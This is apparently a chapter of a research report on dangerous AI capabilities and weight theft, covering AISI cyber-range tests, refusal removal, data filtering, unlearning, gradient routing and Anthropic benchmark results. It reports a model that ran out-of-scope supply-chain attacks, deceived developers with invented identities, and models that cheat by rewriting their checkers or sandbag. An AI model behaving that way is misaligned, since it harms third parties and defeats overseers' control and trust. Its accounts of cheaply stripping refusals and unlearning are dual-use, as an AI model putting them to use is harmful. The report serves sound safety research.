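On 28 September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship model, had carried out unrequested attacks in simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the test. AISI gave the model a simulated security assignment and watched whether it attacked software outside the permitted scope. In 29.2 percent of runs the model completed a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other systems depend on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs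 and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It still occasionally completed supply-chain attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

These percentages describe what the model did unprompted, which is a propensity in Sharkey and colleagues' sense. They are a poor measure of skill, because a model that attacks without being asked in 29.2 percent of runs might succeed much more often on request. AISI's main reservation was that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. AISI also notes that OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour, but a second set of runs with the classifiers on would be stronger evidence of whether they do.

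In December AISI measured skill more directly. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which AISI built without planting a route for the attacker to find. AISI gave the models network access but no login credentials, and told them to gain administrative control of the network's research section. To get through the defences, the models designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

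GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test. The costs are based on OpenAI's prices for tokens, the units of text a model processes, so someone running stolen weights would pay a different amount. Still, a cost in the hundreds of dollars would be a small obstacle to an attacker who needs to get into only one network.

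Some conditions made the simulation easier for the models. Nobody was defending the network, and AISI had turned off one Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. Other conditions may have held the models back. Engadget reports that AISI considers the results a minimum, which the models' abilities probably exceed.

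AISI also blocked internet access. In another test, on GPT-5.6 Sol, it had allowed access so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would, and OpenAI reports that the model took two unsanctioned actions. Blocking access makes it safer to test a model without its classifiers, but makes the test less like a real attack.

### Skills hidden by training

Testers learn nothing about refusals by removing a classifier, because refusals are part of the weights. Researchers first used models much smaller than Mythos 5 to study whether fine-tuning removes a skill or only hides it.

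Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, trained small models on artificial tasks. They knew what skill each task required, so they could look for it inside the models after fine-tuning them on new tasks. Fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying skill. It usually added a thin layer of behaviour on top, which they called a "wrapper", that made the skill look as if it had changed. After a little more training on a task that needed the old skill, the models started using it again. Small language models trained on simple children's stories showed a similar pattern.

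These experiments showed why a safety behaviour might be easy to remove, but a model that has learned one artificial task is very different from a commercial chatbot. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues hid skills in ordinary language models, which are more similar. They trained each model to use a skill only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Because they knew the skill was there, they could check whether a given method of drawing it out worked without the password.

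A few high-quality demonstrations of the task were often enough to bring the hidden skill back completely. Training on one hidden skill could also bring back others, even those locked behind a different password. Training only on scores of the model's answers, without demonstrations, still often recovered the skill, but less reliably. How hard a skill is to recover therefore depends on who is trying. People who can already do a task can supply good demonstrations of it, but people who want the model because they lack the skill may have none. In biology, they may also have no cheap way to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

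In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested open-weight models that people use, before and after removing the safeguards. The models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and had between 0.5 billion and 405 billion weights. The researchers measured how much the models knew about dangerous biology, chemistry and cyber topics, and how often they refused. The "safety gap", the difference in dangerous capability between the two versions, widened as the models got larger.

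If refusal rates stay the same while knowledge grows, refusals hide more with each generation of models. Suppose, for illustration, that a small model can answer 40 percent of a set of dangerous questions correctly and a large one 70 percent, and that both agree to answer one question in ten. With refusals, a user gets correct answers to 4 percent of the questions from the small model and 7 percent from the large one, so the two look almost equally safe. Without refusals, the figures are 40 and 70 percent, so refusals hide 36 points of the small model's ability and 63 points of the large one's.

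Anthropic reported in its 2026 system cards that refusals lowered scores in its red-teaming exercises and some of its automated biology tests, so it took several of the Mythos 5.1 scores on those tests from the helpful-only snapshot. Refusals did not cause this problem on two other automated tests, which involved predicting or designing biological sequences, so Anthropic used the final model for those. Refusals can therefore hide a model's ability on some biology tests but not on others.

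Removing a model's refusals can be incomplete and may also weaken its other abilities. Anthropic noticed that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 still considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of biology tasks, though it did not think this changed its conclusions. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic suspected that weaknesses such as over-optimistic planning were somewhat more pronounced in the helpful-only version than in the finished product. This could be because removing the refusals damaged other abilities, or because the snapshot came from earlier in training. Without a direct comparison of the two versions on the same tasks, it is unclear which explanation is right, but either would mean that the exercises somewhat understated what the finished weights can do.

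A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. The password-locked models were an artificial case of this. Anthropic says that its monitoring found no sandbagging in Mythos 5.1.

### Whether an outsider could do as well

All these tests depend on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best. Developers and AISI have good tools and skilled staff, and AISI has the developer's cooperation. A thief would work without the developer's help but could take much longer. A test score can therefore overestimate or underestimate what a particular attacker would get from the weights.

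In cybersecurity, the developer's advantage looks small. Anthropic ran ExploitBench with the standard software supplied with the benchmark, which others could use too. Encouraging the model to keep trying raised Mythos 5's average by only 0.31 flags, and Mythos 5.1's by 0.81. In the Zero Energy test, the models were given a goal and worked out their own approach. Even so, Help Net Security reports that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could have improved the results, and that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Mathur adds AISI's point that a real attacker would first have to get into the network, then avoid or outpace any security team watching it.

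In biology, much more depends on the person using the model. Anthropic found that getting the best scientific performance out of a model took substantial expertise in science and experience with language models, and often repeated attempts. It also found that capabilities "rapidly diminished" when users steered the model badly. In the chemistry exercises, participants with more expertise got more out of the model, but non-experts with the model still did significantly better than those with only the internet. Anthropic also asked some of its science fellows to design a harmful agent using Mythos 5.1. Their plans were only marginally feasible, and they had to rely on their own knowledge to ask questions that drew out useful information.

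A biologist working for a government could probably supply the missing expertise, but an amateur with the same stolen weights might get much less from them than Anthropic's testers did. Anthropic expects better software and prompting to reduce some of the weaknesses its testers found, such as invented citations and losing track of constraints in long sessions, so the amateur's disadvantage may shrink over time. The model's lack of original ideas persisted even when testers tried to overcome it.

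In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models, OpenAI tried to estimate how much a capable and hostile user could get from the weights, including skills the released model would not have. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, removed the model's refusals and also trained it with reinforcement learning to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They gave it web browsing for the biology tasks and a coding environment for the cybersecurity tasks.

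The resulting models did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged below its "High" risk level in both fields. gpt-oss might let people do slightly more in biology than other open-weight models did, but it was not a substantial advance over them. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

OpenAI's researchers had better training software and more experience than most people who download a model, so their result is a reasonable upper estimate of what an outsider could have achieved at that time. It is a weaker guide to later attempts because training methods keep improving. The model they tested also remained below o3 even after hostile training. Mythos 5 produced working exploits in most of its Firefox attempts without any further training, so a thief would start with a much more dangerous model than the one OpenAI tested.

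## Experiments that remove hazardous knowledge

OpenAI trained gpt-oss as an attacker might, to measure how much dangerous skill could be added to a finished model. Other researchers have run similar attacks on models whose makers had tried to keep one subject out of the weights. In these experiments, the attacker has a full copy of the weights and trains the model on the missing subject. Researchers then estimate how much training it needs to match a model whose makers did not try to exclude the subject. Most of this work concerns knowledge, chiefly of biology and medicine, because researchers can find it in a body of text and test it with exam questions.

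### Filtering the training data

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), AISI and the University of Oxford ran one of the most thorough of these experiments, *Deep Ignorance*. They trained some language models from scratch on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove the biology most relevant to weapons, then tried to teach the filtered models that biology. To avoid handling dangerous material, they used a harmless stand-in, WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote on subjects such as dual-use virology and bioterrorism.

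The filter first searched the training data for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on these subjects. Just over 90 percent of the training documents contained too few of the terms to be flagged and passed without further review. A small classifier could then check the rest, so that ordinary biology articles would not be removed merely for mentioning pathogens. The classifier used less than 1 percent as much computing as training the model.

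The team preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For most of the training data, it skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word list caught, 8.42 percent of the total. For a last phase of training on more instructive text, it made one version filtered by the word list alone, which removed 9.36 percent of documents, and one filtered by both the word list and the classifier, which removed 4.96 percent.

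Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The team trained them only until they could answer 50 percent of WMDP-Bio questions correctly, where guessing would score 25 percent. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, so even a score of 50 percent could be misleading. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also added a version that measures the probability the model assigns to each option without showing it the options together.

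On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. When they could compare the options, they did worse than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking suppressed the right answers more. Circuit breaking is a rival safeguard that uses fine-tuning to scramble a model's internal processing of harmful text. Filtering did not noticeably lower scores on tests of common sense, reading and 53 academic subjects.

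The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, on 305 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack throughout, whereas earlier research had found that safeguards added after training fail within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats. Filtering did badly in one test, where manipulating the model's internal signals raised its multiple-choice score. The manipulation did not work when the model could not compare the options, so the team suspects that it had only improved the model's guessing.

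Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which comes to about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. The team concedes that anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands, and Casper and colleagues note that such attacks may cost only tens of dollars. Suitable training text is likely to cost more than the computing. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and material that is actually dangerous would probably be harder to assemble.

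The text is therefore likely to be the main obstacle, mostly for amateurs. Even for them, the obstacle may be smaller than the experiment suggests if *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* is right that the models' numerical form explains the result.

Someone with the weights may be able to get hazardous answers from a filtered model without retraining it, by putting the relevant text in the prompt. The team produced 1,000 questions, each answerable from the abstract of a biology paper. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no safeguard withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

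The team argues that if a search engine can find the text, a person could read it directly, so the model adds little. This argument is persuasive for a single fact but less so for a task that requires finding and combining many papers. Among people, experts search their own field better than novices do. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether the same is true of large models.

The team suggests that a company hosting its model could use this weakness by keeping sensitive reference material in a database and connecting the model to it only for trusted users. Anyone who stole the weights would then get neither the facts nor the database.

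### Finer filters and larger models

Dangerous passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, and models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from stray quotations in its English training documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights while preserving knowledge of the rest of biology.

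The largest model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When whole documents were filtered instead, the equivalent unfiltered model used about one-thirtieth of the computing. The filtered models scored close to chance on medical exam questions and did only slightly worse in other subjects.

The 7,000-fold figure describes how little the model knows at release. To measure how hard it is to teach, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered one. At the largest size, the model trained without medical tokens needed 13 times as much text as a model that had unlearned medicine. The model trained with whole-document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much, far below the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. The two experiments used different subjects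 and compared filtering with different safeguards, so neither ratio holds in general.

Filtering left larger models further behind unfiltered ones, but larger models needed less retraining to catch up, as a share of their original training computation. Commercial models are far larger than any in these experiments, and it is unclear which trend would matter more for them.

Filtering has also failed in some cases. Casper and colleagues report that one form of it was ineffective on gpt-oss, and that filtering niche scientific topics did not build a durable safeguard, but removing entire fields worked better. They add that comparisons are difficult because developers often do not publish how much data they removed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still ranks control of the training data as one of the two most important ways to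 manage the risks of open-weight models. AISI took part in *Deep Ignorance*, so its assessment is not independent, but it also cites work by Anthropic in which filtering reduced harmful capabilities and kept useful ones.

### What unlearning changes

A developer who has already trained a model can try unlearning. One widely used method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), changes the model's internal representation, the pattern of numbers it computes as it reads. RMU fine-tunes the model until this pattern resembles a random one for text on the forbidden subject, while keeping the pattern for other text as it was. When a user asks about the forbidden subject, the model is in effect working from noise. Simpler methods train the model to assign lower probability to hazardous answers.

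Unlearning methods make a model answer badly, but the model may still contain the knowledge. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) tested models with 7 and 8 billion weights that had unlearned material on biological and cyber attacks. After unlearning with one of the simpler methods, answers to questions about this material scored 1.27 on average. Fine-tuning on harmless public text then raised the average to 6.2.

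*Erase or Hide?* (2025) gives stronger evidence that the knowledge had survived. Its researchers made a 3-billion-weight Llama model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on 10 or 30 percent of them, and tested it on the others. The model recovered much of what the retraining had not covered, so it must have kept that knowledge in some form. Measurements inside the models suggest that unlearning strengthened signals against the right answer more than it weakened signals for it.

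*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that a few examples on the forbidden subject, or on related subjects, fully restored knowledge that models had unlearned through representation misdirection. Some attacks on biology knowledge also restored cybersecurity knowledge. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, whereas in *Erase or Hide?* retraining on harmless text restored it in most models. The difference may lie in the unlearning method or in how close the harmless text was to the forbidden subject.

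Almost anyone able to fine-tune a model could easily undo current unlearning methods. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that this takes dozens of training examples and a few minutes. Developers of new defences often report that they withstand thousands of examples or more, but Casper and colleagues found that even the best fail within several hundred training steps when outsiders attack them. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) adds that methods designed to resist retraining lose efficiency, stability or performance on ordinary tasks. On this evidence, unlearning is, like refusal training, a safeguard that fine-tuning can remove.

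### Confining knowledge to part of the model

Gradient routing trains the model on the hazardous text but controls where the knowledge is stored. Each training example produces a gradient, which specifies how to adjust every weight to improve the model's prediction. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) block part of the gradient so that examples on a chosen subject mainly change one reserved region of the network. After training, the developer deletes that region, which should remove the knowledge.

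In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined the method. Hazardous examples update only the reserved weights, and the model is also trained on ordinary text with those weights switched off, so that it learns to work without them.

The main advantage of routing is that it can work with imperfect labels. If a filter misses a hazardous document, the model can learn everything in it. With routing, once the reserved weights begin to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject also adjusts mostly those weights. Shilov and colleagues showed this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. In one run they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as it would have learned from ordinary training on 965,000 tokens, less than 1 percent of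 the unlabelled amount. Less Spanish leaked into the remaining weights of larger models, though the largest model tested had only 64 million weights.

They then removed biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on English Wikipedia, and compared routing with filtering and RMU. Biology made up 3.7 percent of the 3.7 billion tokens, or about 137 million. The strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much biology text an attacker needed to bring each model up to the level of a model trained on all the data.

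| Limit on biology | Fine-tuning steps to recover | Biology text needed | Share of the biology in the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU unlearning | 50 | 13 million tokens | about 10% |
| Filter, biology only | 325 | 85 million tokens | about 62% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million tokens | about 67% |
| Routing, then deletion | 350 | 92 million tokens | about 67% |

With filtering or routing, the attacker had to supply around two-thirds as much biology as the original data held. That is close to teaching the subject from scratch, so the knowledge was largely missing. After RMU, a tenth was enough, which suggests that much of the knowledge remained. Routing worked as well as the strict filter and retained more medicine and chemistry, but it reduced computing efficiency by about 5 percent.

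Shilov and colleagues call their models a proof of concept because the models are orders of magnitude smaller than leading systems and too weak to be tested for dangerous capabilities. They expect that routing, like filtering, will not stop a model from using hazardous information in its prompt.

Routing produces two models from one training run, one with the reserved weights and one without. Shilov and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a developer could give the full version to trusted biosecurity researchers and the reduced version to everyone else. But the full version contains the skill, so a company that keeps it has to protect it like any other dangerous model. A thief who takes the full version gets the skill without the recovery effort that the table shows for the reduced version.

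### Blocking what a model could learn later

The difference between what a model knows and how readily it learns is also the starting point of *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, from September 2026. For an attacker who takes one small training step, the paper derives a limit on how much the forbidden ability can improve:

gain ≤ η × L × ‖g‖ + terms of order η²

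Here η is the size of the step and L is the fastest rate at which the ability can change with the weights. The last factor, ‖g‖, is the size of the part of the attacker's gradient that affects the forbidden ability. Unlearning lowers the ability at release but does not specifically reduce ‖g‖.

The researchers checked this on a 2-billion-weight model, using a benchmark of facts about invented authors. They applied RMU to stop the model from learning about 20 authors it had never read about, then trained it on facts about them that the defence had not used. Its score for how readily it reproduces such facts rose from 0.032 to 0.257, and from 0.112 to 0.326 with another unlearning method.

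Gradient sealing tries to reduce ‖g‖ directly by nearly closing some of the model's internal gates, which control how much of a signal passes through each part of the network. A nearly closed gate passes almost no gradient, so training can barely adjust the weights behind it. The developer first trains a disposable copy of the model on a sample of the forbidden subject and records which gates open wider. The developer then fine-tunes the original model to keep those gates nearly closed on that subject while preserving its ordinary abilities.

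The gains were uneven. On a 7-billion-weight model that already had hazardous knowledge, the researchers sealed the gates and then fine-tuned the model on related text for 125 steps. It answered 34.13 percent of the WMDP biology questions correctly, compared with 65.36 percent for the undefended model. But RMU held the score to 34.83 percent, so sealing added less than a percentage point of protection. RMU's resistance suggests the attack was mild, since longer attacks in other studies had defeated it. The attack ran for 150 steps in all, compared with 10,000 in *Deep Ignorance*, so the result is weak evidence of what a patient attacker would achieve.

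The invented-author tests, in which the model begins without the knowledge, covered six models. Sealing helped most of the smaller ones, though usually by a small margin over the best rival method. It did not help the 9-billion-weight Qwen model against training on facts the defence had not seen. After five rounds of that training, the sealed model scored 92.85 percent and the undefended one 90.92 percent. When the defender had used the same text the attacker would later use, sealing halved the score after five rounds to 45.08 percent, but the attacker could still reach 96.11 percent at some stage while keeping the model useful.

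The paper counts an attack as successful only if the model also keeps most of its ordinary ability. The reasoning is that an attacker who ruins the model has mainly trained it on new data instead of exploiting what it already knew. But someone who wants help with one weapon may not mind if the model gets worse at everything else, so a defence that works by this definition may still fail against that person.

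### From facts to agentic skill

All the recovery results above concern factual subjects or, in one case, a language. Even WMDP-Cyber, the benchmark's section on computer attacks, consists of multiple-choice questions and does not require the model to break into anything. *Deep Ignorance* likewise cautions that its biology questions do not directly measure the ability to do harm, which may also require skills such as using tools.

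Filtering out scientific knowledge made the models in *Deep Ignorance* hard to retrain, but filtering out toxic text has not reliably done so, and has sometimes made models easier to manipulate through their prompts. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that precise knowledge comes from a few documents, while a tendency such as rudeness can emerge without any particular fact. Under this hypothesis, word lists and classifiers work because facts about pathogens have a distinctive vocabulary and appear in a small share of documents.

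Planning, debugging and persistence are probably harder still to filter. A model can learn to read an error message and try again from almost any programming forum, and can learn to split up a job from recipes, repair manuals and project reports. A filter that removed all such text would remove most of what makes the model useful. This is an inference, because none of the filtering experiments above tried to remove such a general skill. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit a narrower skill, offensive hacking, when it is so closely intertwined with defensive security.

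Rathi and Radford also note that their classifier looks for medical content, while the target is any text that makes the model better at medicine, and some of that text may not be medical. The approximation worked well for medicine, but it is hard to say what a classifier should look for when a skill has no vocabulary of its own.

The nearest direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where models practise many agentic skills. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied routing to reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. They added two sets of new neurons to each model. When a monitor flagged an attempt as cheating, only one set learned from it, and they deleted that set after training.

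In the main test, an 8-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic puzzles and also returned the code that checked its answers, so it could cheat by rewriting the check. The monitor detected only one of three ways to cheat. When the researchers penalised flagged attempts, the model dropped that method and cheated in another way about 26 percent of the time. With routing, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. In another test, a 32-billion-parameter model was trained on recordings of agentic coding that included cheating. After routing, it never cheated, even when prompts encouraged it to.

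Routing can therefore confine something a model learns by acting, even when the monitor misses some of it. But reward hacking is a propensity, and these tests measured how often the model cheated, not how much retraining would make it cheat again. Cheating also occurs in particular attempts that a monitor can flag, whereas planning and debugging occur in nearly every successful attempt, honest or not. A developer who routed all those attempts away would lose the ability the training was meant to produce.

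If general agentic skill remains, it may also make missing facts less of an obstacle. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could already use a paragraph they were given. An agent that can search, read and correct its mistakes might find the paragraph itself, although the experiment did not test that. Missing practice would be harder to make up for this way, because there may be no document to look up. This is one reason to withhold risky tasks from reinforcement learning as well as risky text from pretraining.

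## Models that were not trained on the risky skill

In 2026 Anthropic released one commercial model whose cyber skill it had tried to reduce during training, and at least two that it did not deliberately train on cyber tasks. It tested them on many of the same benchmarks as Mythos 5, so their scores give some idea of how much dangerous skill a model picks up from general training.

### What Anthropic held back

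Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, a week after announcing that it would limit the release of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was unusually good at cyberattacks, and Anthropic wanted to test new safeguards on weaker models, starting with Opus 4.7, before releasing a model as capable as Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic put classifiers around Opus 4.7 and experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" its cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them while leaving its other abilities alone. The phrase could cover several methods, including data filtering and unlearning.

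In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi judged Opus 4.7 more capable overall than Opus 4.6 but about equal in cyber skill. A partly successful attempt to reduce cyber skill during training would produce that pattern, but other evidence fits less well. In the Anthropic report *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could steal simulated funds from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview were the only models that could exploit one of the contracts. Comparing Opus 4.7 with a copy trained without the attempted reduction would show how much it lowered the model's cyber skill.

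Anthropic did not deliberately train two later models, Claude Sonnet 5 in June and Claude Opus 5 in July, on cybersecurity tasks, and it attributes whatever cyber skill they have to general improvement. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* describes the resulting weakness at exploits as deliberate. Anthropic's claim in the Opus 5 system card is narrower, because a model can learn a good deal about security without deliberate training. Its pretraining text comes largely from the public internet, and ordinary programming tasks teach it to trace crashes and memory errors. Anthropic's description of the training data does not mention removing security material, so the limit seems to apply to the model's training tasks and not to its pretraining text.

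Opus 4.8, released between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5, is harder to classify because Anthropic does not say in the cyber chapter of the model's system card whether it held back cyber training. Opus 4.8 is therefore mainly useful as a point of comparison.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The table uses three of the tests from "Tests of one model with its safeguards on and off", again with the classifiers off. In the Firefox test, a model earns partial credit for gaining some control over the program.

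| Model | Firefox: partial control or better | Firefox: full exploit | OSS-Fuzz: crash or better | OSS-Fuzz: targets at top grade | ExploitBench: average flags, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 35.2% | 1.2% | — | 0 | 3.7 |
| Sonnet 5 | 13.2% | 0% | 54.5% | 0 | 4.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 8.8% | 38.5% or 61.5% | 0 | 5.6 |
| Mythos Preview | 86.8% | 70.8% | 76.7% | 12 | 9.9 |
| Opus 5 | 87.2% | 52.4% | 79.4% | 4 | 10.1 |
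| Mythos 5 | 90.0% | 88.4% | 80.0% | 13 | 10.8 |

Anthropic's system cards give conflicting OSS-Fuzz results for Opus 4.8. According to the Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 cards, Opus 4.8 scored on 38.5 percent of targets. According to the Sonnet 5 card, it failed on 38.5 percent, which would mean it scored on 61.5 percent, the figure used in "Tests of one model with its safeguards on and off". Anthropic probably swapped successes and failures in one of the cards. Opus 5 scored 41 points above the lower figure and 18 points above the higher one.

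Opus 5 found faults in OSS-Fuzz almost exactly as often as Mythos 5, but it reached the top grade on 4 targets, while Mythos 5 did so on 13. Opus 5 reached the next grade down on 6 more. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at identifying vulnerabilities but weaker at developing exploits.

Anthropic draws the same conclusion from the Firefox test, but that test supplies the crashes in advance, so partial credit measures an early stage of exploitation rather than the ability to find faults. The scores are more informative about how often a model that gained partial control went on to complete the attack, which is where the three models differ most. Opus 4.8 did so in 22 of 172 attempts (13 percent), Opus 5 in 131 of 218 (60 percent), and Mythos 5 in 221 of 225 (98 percent).

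Cheng and colleagues explain why those steps are harder. A crash shows that an attacker can reach a fault, but not that the attacker can use it to do harm. That requires turning the fault into a reliable way of reading or changing memory, then combining several such abilities to get past the program's defences. The hardest barrier in the ExploitBench results was V8's internal sandbox, which isolates the memory that holds a web page's objects. Mythos Preview was the only model tested that could reliably get through it.

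Opus 5 still improved greatly at developing exploits without cyber training. It produced 99 complete exploits in 410 ExploitBench attempts, compared with 2 for Opus 4.8 and 132 for Mythos 5. In the Firefox test, it produced about six times as many as Opus 4.8. Leaving out cyber training may have kept Opus 5 behind Mythos 5, but it did not keep the skill out of the weights.

A model can improve generally without improving on every cyber test. Sonnet 5 was better than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, at coding and most agentic work, and it scored slightly higher on ExploitBench and the Firefox test. But on CyberGym, where the model reproduces known faults from a description, Sonnet 5 succeeded on 52.7 percent of tasks, compared with 65.2 percent for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not explain the drop in its cyber results.

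Refusals may partly explain Sonnet 5's lower CyberGym score. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cyber requests in its coding product much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, and that it refuses more legitimate ones too. These learned refusals remain when the classifiers are turned off. If some of them carried over into CyberGym, the lower score would partly reflect a tendency to refuse that further training could reverse. Testing a helpful-only version would show whether this happened.

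### Attacks on whole networks

Opus 5 came closer to Mythos 5 on attacks that chain together ordinary weaknesses. AISI tested early versions of Opus 5 on simulated company networks and judged its cyber skill similar to that of Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Opus 5 took over the simplest network from start to finish in 8 of 10 attempts, which AISI considered comparable to the other two models' results. No model took over a similar network with antivirus software and other basic defences, but Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one further than any previous model. It was less consistent, however, and completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5.

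The networks contain weaknesses common in real companies, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker has to find these weaknesses and use them in the right order across many machines. This requires patience, record-keeping and recovery from mistakes, which a model can learn from any long programming task. Taking over a browser depends more on specialised knowledge of how memory behaves. General training plausibly carries over more fully to attacking networks than to taking over browsers, though AISI ran only ten attempts on each network, and nobody was defending them.

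Results on CyScenarioBench, a private benchmark from the security company Irregular, point the other way. The benchmark simulates multi-stage operations in networks with responsive monitoring and simulated employees. On the nine challenges that Anthropic used, Opus 5 had an average success rate of 33.7 percent, compared with 47.0 percent for Mythos 5, 24.4 percent for Opus 4.8 and 3.3 percent for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 may therefore be less able than Mythos 5 to cope with a network that responds, but nine challenges are too few to measure the difference reliably.

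The time allowed per task also seems to matter. ExploitGym, a public benchmark, contains 869 known vulnerabilities that models try to turn into working exploits. thezvi points out in *Claude Opus 5* that the model came close to Mythos 5 with two hours per task but fell behind with six. Extra time helps only a model that can keep making progress, so a short test may miss some of the skill a model would gain from practice at long attacks.

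### Other explanations for the gap

Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 does not isolate the effect of leaving out cyber training, because the two models differ in other ways. They belong to different product classes, and Opus 5 is cheaper. Anthropic considers Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5. A difference in size, data or general training could produce some or all of the gap in exploitation between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

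Mythos Preview gives a stronger reason to doubt that a lack of cyber training fully explains Opus 5's weakness at exploitation. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not train that model on security tasks either, and that its skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Mythos Preview still produced full Firefox exploits more often than Opus 5 did, and it reached the top OSS-Fuzz grade on three times as many targets. If the article is right, the lack of cyber training cannot be the whole reason.

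One of Mythos Preview's exploits shows that general training can produce advanced exploitation skill. Seunghyun Lee, who helped create ExploitBench, told Cheng and colleagues that he and another expert had once discussed the same plan of attack and dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried it out without any public information about the technique.

A developer could settle the question by training two copies of a model in the same way, except that one also practises cyberattacks, and comparing them on attacks and ordinary programming. The developer would then measure how much further training the copy without that practice needs to catch up. The data-filtering studies in "Experiments that remove hazardous knowledge" did this for facts, but Anthropic's system cards contain no such comparison for attack skill.

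The cards show that Anthropic did not rely only on leaving the risky skill out of training. Because Opus 5 approached Mythos 5 on some tests, Anthropic gave it classifiers much like Fable 5's. The classifiers had a far larger effect than any difference in training. Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.8 percent of the CyberGym faults without its safeguards and 1.0 percent with them, and the safeguards reduced its Firefox score to zero.

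Customers did benefit from the weaker skill. Opus 5 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, which helps programmers repair their own software, though its classifiers still block the same search in compiled programs. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected the classifiers to intervene about 85 percent less often than on Fable 5. When Anthropic later released Fable 5.1, it set that model's classifiers to trigger more readily than Opus 5's because Fable 5.1 had more cyber skill in its weights. Limiting a risky skill in training can therefore make a hosted model more convenient to use, even if someone who stole the weights would still have a model capable of cyberattacks.

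### What a base model can already do

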